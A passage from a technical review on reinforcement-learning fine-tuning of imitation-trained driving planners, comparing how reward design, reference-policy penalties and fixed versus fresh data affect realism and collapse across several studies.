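*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger reference, a large traffic model that was trained on human driving and had access to the whole scene. The policy received extra reward for actions that were likely under this model and a KL penalty for departing from it. Realism rose from 0.710 for self-play alone to 0.741, compared with 0.766 for the best imitation model. The distance from the recorded paths fell from 12.7 to 4.1 metres, but the imitation model's was only 1.5 metres.

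Neither study tested the policies with real drivers. Replayed traffic shows whether a policy is compatible with what people did on one occasion, but not how they would respond to an unusual manoeuvre.

### Conditions that separate collapse from success

The five fine-tuning experiments differ in many ways besides their results. The table compares the imitation-trained policies before and after fine-tuning without a cloning loss or reference-policy penalty.

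| Policy | Experience | What the training signal covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline planner | Fixed drives | Failures and closeness to a human path | Much worse |
| Planner trained on preferences | Fixed pairs | Recorded driving over rule-breaking | Collapse |
| Language model that writes coordinates | New plans in recorded scenes | Overlaps | Slightly fewer overlaps, less human-like |
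| Language model in CARLA | New drives | Arrival and violations | Slightly worse |
| Indoor robot | New plans in simulated rooms | Arrival, progress, clearance and smoothness | Better |

Both severe failures happened when training on fixed data, which suggests that collecting new experience during training helps prevent them. Fixed data can be enough, however, if the training signal also covers actions other than the demonstrated ones. ZTRS learned from recorded scenes without imitation, but it had rule-based scores for every candidate trajectory, so it did not depend on a critic's estimates.

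Covering many alternatives does not help if most of them are implausible. The Toyota team also trained a planner on drives made by choosing at random among the 4,096 trajectories. With a cloning weight of 0.2, it completed 67.0% of the route in ordinary scenes but collided in 74.2% of the dangerous ones. The collision rate was 28.1% when the training drives came from two noisy versions of an imitation-trained planner. The team suspects that the critic rates driving straight on highly, even when the car should stop, because it compares well with random swerving. Data that includes near misses and recoveries would give the critic a more useful comparison.

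A complete reward appears to matter too. When the Toyota team removed the term for staying close to a human path, route completion fell from 46.5% to 26.5%, even though the cloning loss was still on. The rest of the reward only penalised failures, so nothing else in it encouraged progress. By contrast, Chang and colleagues removed the reward for reaching a goal without losing performance, as long as the policy was kept close to its reference model. Reward and imitation can therefore partly replace each other, but behaviour that neither encourages is left to chance.

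No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance must be inferred from quite different systems. A direct test would train one planner with and without imitation, on fixed and fresh data, and with a sparse and a detailed reward. If the critic's errors are the main cause of collapse, fresh data should prevent it even with the sparse reward. If missing reward terms matter more, the planner should still drive badly on fresh data until the reward covers progress, comfort and the conventions of other drivers.
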